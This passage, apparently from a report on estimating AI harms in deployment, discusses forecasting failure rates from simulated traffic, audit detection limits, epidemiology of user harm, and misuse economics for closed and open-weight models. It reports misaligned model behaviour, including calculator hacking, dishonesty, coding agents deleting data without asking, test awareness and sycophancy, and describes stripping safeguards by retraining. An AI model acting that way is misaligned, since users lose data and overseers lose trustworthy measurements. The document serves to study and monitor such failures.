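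Williams and colleagues defend the simulation by pointing out that it beat copying for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But copying is bound to do badly on behaviours that changed, and a developer, who sees only the forecasts before the release, can't know which those will be. The forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviours, and the rate then moved in the predicted direction for five of them. Comparing one simulation with another, as the test of direction did, is probably safer because it cancels some of the errors they share.

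The simulation did predict rates better than the hard prompts did, for six of nine kinds of content (p = 0.047). This result is also shaky, because the team found two mistakes in its analysis after seeing the outcomes, and both had made the simulation look more accurate. Correcting them raised this p-value from 0.006 and the one for the first hypothesis from 0.20. The team discloses the mistakes and doesn't treat the corrected result as confirmatory.

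To find the source of the forecast errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. Because the conversations were the same, any gap between the simulated and real rates must have come from artificial conditions or noise. These accounted for most of the largest errors. With perfectly realistic conditions, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, a problem they have since fixed.

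Changes in traffic will be harder to correct for. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although updates to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. A failure rate measured in March may therefore be wrong in June, even for the same model. Sampling the most recent conversations should help.

### What a clean audit can miss

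All of this concerns misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew to look for. To find new kinds, the team audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. They assumed that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. They wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any of them, which allows 0.5% for each. The detection limit is then the rate θ at which

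P(fewer than 10 cases in 700,000 replies) = 0.005

A behaviour has to have an expected count of about 20 to be this likely to show up ten times, so

**θ ≈ 20/700,000 ≈ 0.003%**

The audit found nothing new, but a behaviour just below the limit would still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion conversations, counting one reply from each. Most conversations have more than one reply, so the real number could be several times higher. That many cases might be fine if the behaviour were calculator hacking, but would be terrible if it were encouraging suicide.

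The limit is looser before a release. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 drew on about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, for which the same calculation gives a limit of 0.01%, or 100,000 cases in a billion. For measuring a behaviour rather than discovering it, OpenAI gives a floor of 1 in 200,000 messages, or 5,000 in a billion. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, yet it would happen 100 times in a billion. For failures this rare, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, much like the methods for estimating rare failures.

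These limits also depend on the audit catching any behaviour that appears ten times in the audited data. The only evidence that it does is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1 and which the audit would have found before the release if OpenAI had been using the method then. Calculator hacking was also the most common form of misaligned behaviour in the study, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would catch much rarer behaviour.

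### Traffic outside the sample

The 1.3 million conversations come only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and use of ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Coding agents and apps built on the API often connect to the most other systems, so a ChatGPT failure rate may be badly wrong for them. Even within ChatGPT, some groups of users can have failure rates far from the average.

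Simulating agents is harder because their actions have consequences. If a conversation includes a command to delete a file, letting an unreleased model repeat it on a live system could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to outside services. They tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. When a judge had to pick the real version from a real and simulated pair, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

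OpenAI has since used this method for two releases. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 when working as a coding agent. Severe actions are ones a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI monitored the model's real use inside the company and found an increase of similar size, which is good evidence for the method.

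In September, OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for severe actions (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). At Astra's rate, a million such tasks would produce about 630 flags. Neither model received a flag at the highest level of severity, where the action is part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, each model's true rate of such actions could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000 tasks, even if the monitor never misses a case.

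Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mix of models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the twelvefold gap suggests that simulated tools are easier to spot than simulated chats. Leaving out the tasks where either model showed such awareness didn't shrink Astra's advantage. OpenAI cautions that the results are evidence about risk inside the company and don't directly measure safety for customers, who use the agent differently.

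A company that deploys an AI agent can simulate its own traffic. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests changes to its customer-service agents on batches of 100 simulated conversations. Tools that could change anything return made-up responses, and the simulation deliberately doesn't extend beyond those responses. These tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server setup. But a batch of 100 with no failures only rules out failure rates above about 3%, so it can reveal a broken feature but is too small to estimate how often a rare harm occurs.

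### From published rates to expected failures

OpenAI's system cards now include forecast failure rates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 replies. Compared with GPT-5.5, it found two significant changes in harmful content: forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that the increase in sexual content didn't materially change the model's overall risk because the absolute rate was still low.

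In a billion replies, these changes mean about 200,000 more cases of forbidden sexual content and 100,000 fewer bad responses on mental health. Most people would probably accept that trade because the mental health failures are more severe, but the percentages alone don't show how many cases it involves. The rates are for the model's output before the product's other safeguards act, so fewer cases reach users.

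Developers still test models on hard prompts, and the results sometimes differ from those in live use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) reports a test in which simulated users pushed the model towards harmful replies about self-harm. The share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% with the previous ChatGPT model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate tripled. Experiments with live users showed no increase. Both results could be accurate if conversations like those in the test are rare, but a small experiment could also miss a real increase. GPT-5.4's rate for self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000 replies, and tripling that would add less than one case to a sample of 10,000.

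In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the move towards measuring failure rates in real traffic. He argues that it hardly matters if someone can trick a model into making hateful statements, so long as they are rare in practice. This argument is reasonable for hateful statements but bad for help with biological weapons, where one success by a determined attacker could outweigh everything else. Hard prompts remain the better test for that risk.

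### Who can check the figures

OpenAI gives a median error for the GPT-5.6 simulation of 1.2 times for harmful content and 1.5 times for misaligned behaviour. These figures come from simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and comparing the result with its real rates. They measure how realistic the simulation is, but not the error from changes in traffic after a release. OpenAI had changed its simulation too much to fairly compare the earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened, so the fifth step of the method failed for that release. OpenAI says it will prioritise such checks. Until it does, readers have to judge the newer forecasts mainly by the older study.

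Outsiders can't do the check themselves because the conversations are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that labs usually can't share them. Outsiders can read the registered forecasts for GPT-5.4, which makes it hard to change a prediction unnoticed. EU law gives researchers a way to get some data held by very large online platforms, but this falls well short of a random sample of chats.

The best public substitute so far is WildChat. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5-series models each write new replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat estimates correctly identified which would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

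Outsiders usually can't see a model's written reasoning, which the graders use to spot dishonesty. Without that reasoning, the average error in estimates of misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be noise. Estimates this rough are useful only for finding large differences between models.

WildChat contains chats with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024, so it may work less well for other companies' models, and nobody has shown that a public dataset can work for agents. An outside auditor could avoid most of these problems by running the frozen graders on the developer's own servers and publishing only the rates. The conversations would stay private, and the developer would no longer be the only one scoring its forecasts.

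## User populations and the methods of epidemiology

A bad reply may not harm anyone, so even a perfectly measured failure rate isn't enough to determine how many people are harmed or whether the model was the cause. Epidemiologists, who study which people fall ill and why, have worked on the same problems for well over a century, and many of their tools also work for chatbots.

### Rates and burdens

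A rate describes how likely people are to fall ill, and a burden is the total number who do.

Incidence is the number of new cases over a period. Prevalence is the share of people who have the condition at a given time. For an uncommon condition in a steady population, prevalence is roughly incidence multiplied by average duration. If 10 in every 100,000 users developed delusions each month, and the delusions lasted four months, about 40 in every 100,000 would have them at any one time. A change to the model that made the delusions last eight months would double the prevalence, even if the number of new cases each month stayed the same.

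Epidemiologists divide new cases by person-time to account for differences in how long people use something. A thousand people who use a chatbot for a year contribute 1,000 person-years, as do 12,000 people who use it for a month. Hours of use may be a better measure. Ten million people who use a chatbot for an hour a day accumulate as many hours as 60 million who use it for ten minutes a day. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people now use ChatGPT more often and for a broader range of tasks than before, so counting users alone would understate the growth in exposure.

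Relative risk, or RR, is the incidence among exposed people divided by the incidence among unexposed people. An RR of 1.2 means that exposed people are 20% more likely to fall ill. The uplift ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose for deliberate misuse has the same form, since it is performance with the model divided by performance without it. If people can't do the task at all without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible.

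The population attributable fraction connects relative risk to burden. It is the share of all cases that wouldn't have happened without the exposure. Let p be the share of people with the exposure (not a failure rate, as it was before) and I₀ the incidence among everyone else. The incidence in the whole population is then

(1 − p) × I₀ + p × RR × I₀ = I₀ × (1 + p(RR − 1))

Without the exposure it would be I₀, so the excess is I₀ × p(RR − 1). Dividing the excess by the total gives

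**population attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))**

With a relative risk of 1.2, an exposure that reaches 30% of people accounts for about 5.7% of cases (0.06/1.06). If it reaches 3% of people, it accounts for about 0.6%. In a country with 100,000 cases a year, that is roughly 5,700 cases compared with 600, although the risk to each exposed person is the same.

Surveys give some idea of p for chatbots. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* found that 19.2% of American adolescents and young adults, or about 8.2 million people, had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. If asking for this advice had a relative risk of 1.2 for some illness, it would account for 3.7% of cases in that age group. Estimates from other surveys differ widely. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that 40% of its first-year psychology students had used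 chatbots for this purpose, and cites an early 2024 figure of 5% for American students. At the same relative risk, those shares would give attributable fractions of 7.4% and 1.0%.

The relative risk of 1.2 is made up, and the true figure could be above or below 1. Of the young people who had asked for advice, 92% called it at least somewhat helpful. That doesn't prove the advice improved their health, but if it did, the relative risk would be below 1 and the attributable fraction would be negative, meaning that chatbots prevent cases. A more popular chatbot would then prevent more cases.

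### Small risks to many people

Marmot notes in *Economic and social determinants of disease* that medical training teaches doctors to put the individual patient first. His paper is a commentary on Geoffrey Rose's classic *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), which argued that why one person gets an illness can differ from why the illness is so common in a population.

One of Rose's examples is soft drinking water, which may raise the risk of heart disease. All of Scotland's water is soft, so comparing sick Scots with healthy ones couldn't show the effect of water, only what makes some Scots more susceptible than others. The possible effect appeared when researchers compared regions whose water varied more in hardness. Similarly, if every user of a chatbot gets the same overly flattering model, comparing harmed users with unharmed ones might identify loneliness or past illness as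 the cause and miss the flattery. Researchers would have to compare users of different models or versions.

Rose also argued that a small risk to many people can produce more cases than a large risk to a few. The chance of having a baby with Down syndrome rises steeply with the mother's age, but in populations where most women have children young, most babies with the condition have younger mothers.

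Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and 1% of them face a much higher risk of some harm than the rest:

| | High-risk users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 5 million | 495 million |
| Risk per 100,000 users | 10 | 1 |
| Cases | 500 | 4,950 |
| Share of all cases | 9% | 91% |

Rose described two ways to reduce the total. The high-risk approach protects the most susceptible people, and the population approach tries to lower everyone's risk. Here, a perfect safeguard for the high-risk users would prevent 500 cases, while a change that lowered everyone's risk by 10% would prevent 545. Making a model slightly less flattering might be such a change, because it reaches every user without anyone having to identify who is vulnerable.

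But only about one user in 900,000 would benefit from that 10% reduction. Rose used the term "prevention paradox" for measures that do a lot for a population but almost nothing for most of the people in it. If the change made the chatbot noticeably worse for the other users, it might not be worth making.

### Harm that averages hide

The average risk in the example is 1.09 per 100,000. If the risk to the vulnerable 1% doubled, 500 more of them would come to harm, but the average would rise only to 1.19. A developer watching the average might dismiss the change as noise.

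The low-risk majority has most of the cases only because the gap in risk is fairly small. If the high-risk 1% of users faced more than 99 times the risk of everyone else, they would account for over half of the cases. A gap that large is plausible for the most severe harms. For example, a bad reply about suicide is far more dangerous to someone who is planning it than to someone writing a crime novel. Rose's arithmetic therefore applies better to mild, widespread risks than to emergencies.

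Targeted safeguards can also burden fewer users for each case they prevent. In the example, halving the risk prevents one case per 20,000 high-risk users, compared with one per 200,000 other users. A developer could therefore justify much more intrusive measures for high-risk users, provided it can identify them.

In its first report on teenage users, in October 2026, OpenAI said that teenagers spent an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). If the average were 15 minutes and 2% of teenagers spent three hours on a given day, that 2% would still account for 24% of all the time teenagers spent on ChatGPT that day.

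According to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the report also noted that teenagers stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations that included a reminder to take a break. OpenAI offers this as a sign that its measures work. An epidemiologist would ask how many similar conversations without a reminder also stop within five minutes, since most chats end eventually.

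On the same day, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, had tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. After the launch, the chatbot failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. Testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on over a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and the parents received no alerts.

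According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have finished too early. Common Sense Media says that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. Even if OpenAI is right, a teenager who has a crisis in those first few hours could go unnoticed. The results are consistent with the average of 15 minutes a day, because the tests concern a small group of teenagers at their worst moments.

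### The same advice for different people

Judging a reply against the person who receives it is one way to find concentrated harm before it happens. Kempermann and colleagues started with about 2,700 Reddit posts on health and personal finance, used language models to turn them into general questions, and picked six for each of eight themes, such as managing debt. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions. Safety ratings for the answers fell from about 5 to 3 out of 7 once the judge knew that a user was highly vulnerable.

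People with postgraduate degrees and work experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile listed 14 facts, such as income and debt. OpenAI's o3 served as the judge.

For clients with low vulnerability, the answers scored between 5 and 6, so the generic-user rating of 5 was slightly too harsh. For those with medium vulnerability, financial advice still scored 5, but health advice scored about a point lower. Only the most vulnerable clients had the two-point drop. A generic rating is therefore roughly right for users with medium vulnerability but too generous for the most vulnerable.

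In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues tested whether vulnerable people would get better advice if they explained their situation, by adding one, three or five facts about the client to each question. With more facts, the ratings for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the ratings from a judge without the profile. Ratings did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would probably mention, because the two lists nearly matched. The remaining gap apparently comes from the rest of the profile, which the judge could see and the chatbot couldn't.

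The study can't be used to calculate a burden, because it used only three profiles for each theme and level of vulnerability and didn't estimate how many real users resemble them. It also tested single questions, while a real user might reveal more over a long conversation or use a chatbot that remembers earlier ones. A developer could fill both gaps by measuring failure rates separately for groups of real users and publishing the size of each group.

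### Counting people in distress

OpenAI has published something close to the size of such groups. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show three kinds of warning sign in a given week. An article on the Australian Psychological Society's website, *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, applies the first two shares to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, and the same multiplication works for the third:

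| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The figure for suicidal messages also includes implicit signs, while the figure for users covers only explicit ones.

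OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, raises the number of weekly users to 900 million but gives no new estimate of the share in distress, and neither does a May post on the same subject. By September, OpenAI claimed over a billion users. At the 2025 rates, a billion users would include 1.5 million with signs of suicidal planning, but the rates may well have changed. OpenAI cautioned that they could move materially as its methods and users changed.

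Signs this rare are hard to count. Suppose one user in 10,000 has psychosis, and a detector is right about 99% of people who have it and 99% of people who don't. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 99 of the 100 who have psychosis and wrongly flag 9,999 of those who don't. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and accepts some false alarms to catch enough real cases.

Prevalence estimates depend just as much on the definition used. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier on 620,699 WildChat conversations. The share was 0.21% when counting only real people explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, but 4.90%, or 23 times as high, when counting every conversation that touched on mental health. Even that range may be too precise, because the classifier wrongly flagged 5%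 of unrelated conversations in a check against human labels. At that rate, it would produce a figure of about 5% from a collection with no mental health content.

Comparisons between companies can go wrong in the same way. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective". This is nearly 20 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but Anthropic's figure is a share of conversations rather than users and includes ordinary advice and companionship.

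OpenAI's figures count people in distress who use ChatGPT, not people whom ChatGPT has harmed. A crisis hotline would have a far higher share of suicidal users, and that would be no reason to close it. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of why people with serious mental health problems confide in chatbots, notes that they often struggle to get timely support elsewhere. Some of the 1.2 million people counted may have become worse because of ChatGPT, and others may have called a friend because of it, but the count doesn't distinguish between them. Telling them apart requires a relative risk, which compares what happens to users with what happens to similar people who don't use the product.

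The figures are still useful as a measure of exposure, the N × qₖ in the formula for expected harm, but they don't provide the failure rate. OpenAI estimates that its updates cut the rate of inadequate replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it doesn't give the starting rate, so readers can't convert the reduction into a number of replies. On a set of hard cases, 91% of the new model's replies met OpenAI's standards, up from 77%. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million users would be a mistake, like applying an attack success rate to ordinary traffic, because the 9% was measured only on hard cases.

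### What drug monitoring can add

Drug regulators also have to find rare harms among huge numbers of people, many of whom are already ill. Clinical trials are too small to reveal every side effect, so regulators collect reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers after a drug goes on sale, and compare the number of reports with the number of patients who took it.

Suppose drug A has 200 reports from 10 million patients, and drug B has 50 from 500,000. A has four times as many reports, but B has five times as many per patient. The rate per patient can also mislead, because most side effects go unreported and the unreported share varies between drugs. If doctors report 5% of cases for A and 50% for B, perhaps because B has been in the news, the true rates are 40 per 100,000 for A and 20 for B. Regulators therefore treat a cluster of reports as a signal, meaning a reason to investigate,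 and look for confirmation in studies with a comparison group.

The study of reported harm from chatbots is at an early stage. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that a support group had collected through its website, about half from the people affected and half from friends or family. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Four described a death by suicide. Morrin and colleagues call the results preliminary signal detection and say they cannot be used to estimate prevalence or prove a cause.

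The report counts are unreliable measures of harm even when divided by users. ChatGPT featured in 126 reports, or about one for every 7 million weekly users, but most people who came to harm probably never heard of the survey. Character.AI, a companion app with a far smaller audience, featured in 15, so its rate per user is presumably higher. But the form for friends and family had a tick box for Character.AI, while respondents had to type in Claude or Gemini themselves. A proper reporting system would at least use the same question format for every product.

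An epidemiology of AI use would also need a usable measure of dose. A patient's dose might be 20 milligrams twice a day, but counting hours of ChatGPT use doesn't distinguish homework help from encouragement for a delusion. Adding up hours or messages also misses how one conversation affects the risk of another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look harmless until one knows about an earlier conversation, so the danger of a message can depend on what the user wrote days before.

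Users also choose how much they use a chatbot. Patients who take a drug are usually sicker than those who don't, but their doctors record why they prescribed it, and nobody keeps such records for chatbots. In Morrin and colleagues' sample, 55% of the people who described their own experience had a previous psychiatric diagnosis. Someone who talks to a chatbot all night may be losing sleep because of the chatbot, or may be talking to it because a manic episode is keeping them awake.

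Unlike a pill, the model behind ChatGPT changes every few months. Most of the reports that gave a date put the onset of harm between April and September 2025, and Morrin and colleagues point out that in April OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering. But ChatGPT was also gaining users, and the survey opened in August, when people could easily remember events from that spring and summer. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to know how many people used each version each month and which version was involved in each report. The model might no longer be available by the time they had enough reports.

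Frequent updates can help developers measure harm, because they often release an update to some users before others. If they choose those users at random, the rest serve as a comparison group. Developers would still have to find out who was harmed, often from sources outside the chat, and they would need very large groups. If an update raised the risk of a harm from 1 to 1.2 per 100,000, a relative risk of 1.2, a million users in each group would produce about 12 cases with the update and 10 without it, and chance could easily explain the difference. Each group would need about 43 million users to give an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and only the largest services have enough users.

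## Price, free access and open weights

Chatbots reach hundreds of millions of users partly because they cost little or nothing to use. A lower price increases total use, so a model produces more failures even if its failure rate stays the same. It also makes repeated attempts at misuse cheaper, and free access brings in people who would never have paid and who may ask about different things. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can't observe any of these effects.

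### Cheaper answers and more of them

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for $0.0004 a question.

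The cost of matching a score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead estimates a decline of 5- to 10-fold a year and cites figures from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Many customers move to better models instead of buying last year's performance at a discount, so their bills may fall much more slowly.

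How much a price cut raises use depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage rise in use for each 1% cut in price. If the elasticity e is constant, a 13-fold price cut multiplies use by 13ᵉ, which is 1.7 if e is 0.2, 3.6 if e is 0.5 and 13 if e is 1. The developer would have to cut the failure rate by the same factor to keep the number of failures constant.

The best evidence on elasticity comes from *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) handled by OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. It found that demand was inelastic overall, with e below 1. Businesses with important tasks paid high prices, while many hobbyists chose cheaper models. Total use of some very cheap, fast models rose sharply.

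These results don't establish how many extra failures a price cut causes. Expensive models are often better, which can make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. On the other hand, people gave the cheap models longer inputs, so tokens probably grew faster than queries. In *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026), the research group Epoch AI reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled, but the models were getting better as well as cheaper. Failures can still multiply when demand is inelastic, because that only means use grows by a smaller factor than the price falls.

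### The cost of one success

Suppose a misuser pays c for each attempt, and each attempt independently works with probability p. Let T be the expected number of attempts needed. The misuser always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p has to start over, so

T = 1 + (1 − p)T

Solving this gives T = 1/p, and therefore

**expected cost per success = c / p**

At one cent per attempt and a 0.1% success rate, a success costs $10 on average. By the rule of three, a misuser would need to spend about $30 for a 95% chance of at least one success. If the price per attempt falls 13-fold each year and nothing else changes, the average cost of a success falls to about 77 cents after one year and 6 cents after two. To offset the first year's drop and keep the average at $10, the developer would have to cut the success rate from 0.1% to 0.0077%.

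But the cheapest way to get last year's performance is often to use a new model, which may be easier or harder to misuse than the old one. Success rates can also differ widely between requests, and an average doesn't show this. If one request in ten works 1% of the time and the other nine never work, the average is 0.1%, but a success on the first costs $1 on average and no amount of spending will produce a success on the others.

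Few studies measure the cost of misuse in dollars. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports one, in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. That is a hundred times the cost in the example, but many criminals could afford it. If the benchmark trend applied, the same exploit would cost about $77 a year later.

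Cheap exploits don't seem to have caused a wave of attacks so far. In Epoch AI's data, which Stewart links to, cyber incidents have stayed flat since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Perhaps defenders gain as much from cheap AI as attackers do, or perhaps the price of tokens was never the main obstacle for attackers.

### Bans, limits and skill

A company that runs its own model can make misuse expensive even when tokens are nearly free. Suppose a success takes 1,000 attempts on average, the company bans a misuser after an average of 20 attempts, and a new account costs $5. Each success then costs $260, with $250 going to 50 accounts and $10 to tokens. A 13-fold fall in token prices would save the misuser about $9. Limits on use add delay, and at 100 attempts a day a success would take ten days on average. Identity checks make new accounts harder to get and raise the risk of arrest.

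Someone misusing a model also has to recognise which answers work. If checking each answer takes a minute of a person's time at $20 an hour, a thousand checks cost $333. A novice may be unable to tell a working recipe for a weapon from one that only sounds right, and would still need materials, equipment and practical skill to use it. The price of tokens therefore hardly matters for this kind of misuse.

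Price matters more for hacking, because a computer can often check whether an exploit works. When software makes the attempts and checks the results, most of the cost is computing, which is getting cheaper.

Company controls also have gaps. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that some companies let customers retrain a hosted model, which can override its safety training. Z.AI, which sells open-weight models, published the framework with Concordia AI, a safety organisation. The framework nevertheless acknowledges that identity checks, usage limits and account bans all depend on the developer controlling access.

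### When the price is zero

On a free service, c is already zero, so only these other obstacles deter misusers. Free access also brings in ordinary users whom a subscription would exclude, including many teenagers and people with little money. A subscription also usually leaves a billing record.

Suppose a paid chatbot answers 10 million queries a day, and one in 10,000 comes from someone in a crisis. The company adds a free version that uses the same model and answers another 90 million queries a day, of which five in 10,000 come from someone in a crisis. If the model fails on 1% of these crisis queries, daily failures rise from 10 to 460, a 46-fold increase, while total queries grow tenfold.

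The mix could just as easily shift the other way, for instance if most of the new users wanted help with homework. A developer can find out by measuring failure rates separately for free and paid users, which is especially useful if the free version runs on a smaller model. A high number of failures wouldn't by itself be a reason to start charging, because some of the people who would lose access can't afford a therapist.

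### Models nobody can count

Bans and identity checks protect the public from a dangerous ability only until an open-weight model has it too. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores, and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December. Epoch AI estimates the average lag at four months, and at six to seven months for hacking skills.

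A company that releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can't apply exposure weighting, because it doesn't see the queries and so can't count them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. But a download may sit unused or run a service with a million users. Three million downloads would lead to 3 million queries a day if they averaged one each, and 3 billion if they averaged 1,000.

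Companies that host open models can count their own traffic, as OpenRouter does. Adding up their figures would give a minimum for total use, but would miss people who run the model themselves, and those with something to hide have good reason to do so. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signs, such as misuse of similar closed models and checks on modified versions that people share publicly. These may show what kinds of misuse occur, but not how often.

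The failure rate becomes uncertain as well, because users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues estimate that this may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even for models that resist thousands of steps of retraining. If someone misusing the model spent $50 on retraining and nearly every attempt then worked, each further success would cost about a cent instead of $10, and they would recover the $50 after about five successes.

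The largest models are harder to modify because just running them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the class of models with 3 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though highly motivated ones are a concern. Lack of skill is less of a barrier than it seems, however, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and share the modified model for ordinary users to download, as Tse and colleagues point out.

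A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, but it can't withdraw copies of gpt-oss from other people's computers, and users don't have to install a corrected version. Suppose a model fails 100 times a day and the developer fixes it after a month. If the model is closed, it will have failed about 3,000 times. If it is open and people who account for 40% of its use never install the fix, it will keep failing 40 times a day, or 14,600 times a year.

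Open weights make one term of the formula, the failure rate, easier to measure. Outsiders can run millions of test prompts without the developer's permission and can estimate rare failures with methods that require access to a model's parameters. They can therefore measure the original model's failure rate far more precisely than that of most closed models, but they don't know the scale of use to multiply it by.

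### Testing without a count

If nobody can measure exposure, a developer can test what the model could do in the worst case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends judging open-weight models by the harm they could do after malicious retraining. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way before releasing it. It trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other open and closed models (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The original model's refusal rate hardly matters in such a test, because someone misusing the model would remove the refusals first.

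This testing is expensive, so Tse and colleagues would scale it to the model's abilities. An open model that surpassed the best closed ones would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one far behind them would get a simplified evaluation. This is reasonable, since a weak model adds little to what misusers can already do, but it covers only dangerous abilities. A weak model that gives bad medical advice could still hurt many people if it became popular, and the developer might never know how popular it was.

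Most developers don't adapt their tests to open release. In a RAND study, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed evaluation practices for the particular risks of open weights and reviewed 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of the practices labelled PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

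Another option is to keep dangerous abilities out of the model. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro so that its open release wouldn't push the limits of what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the results were:

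| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
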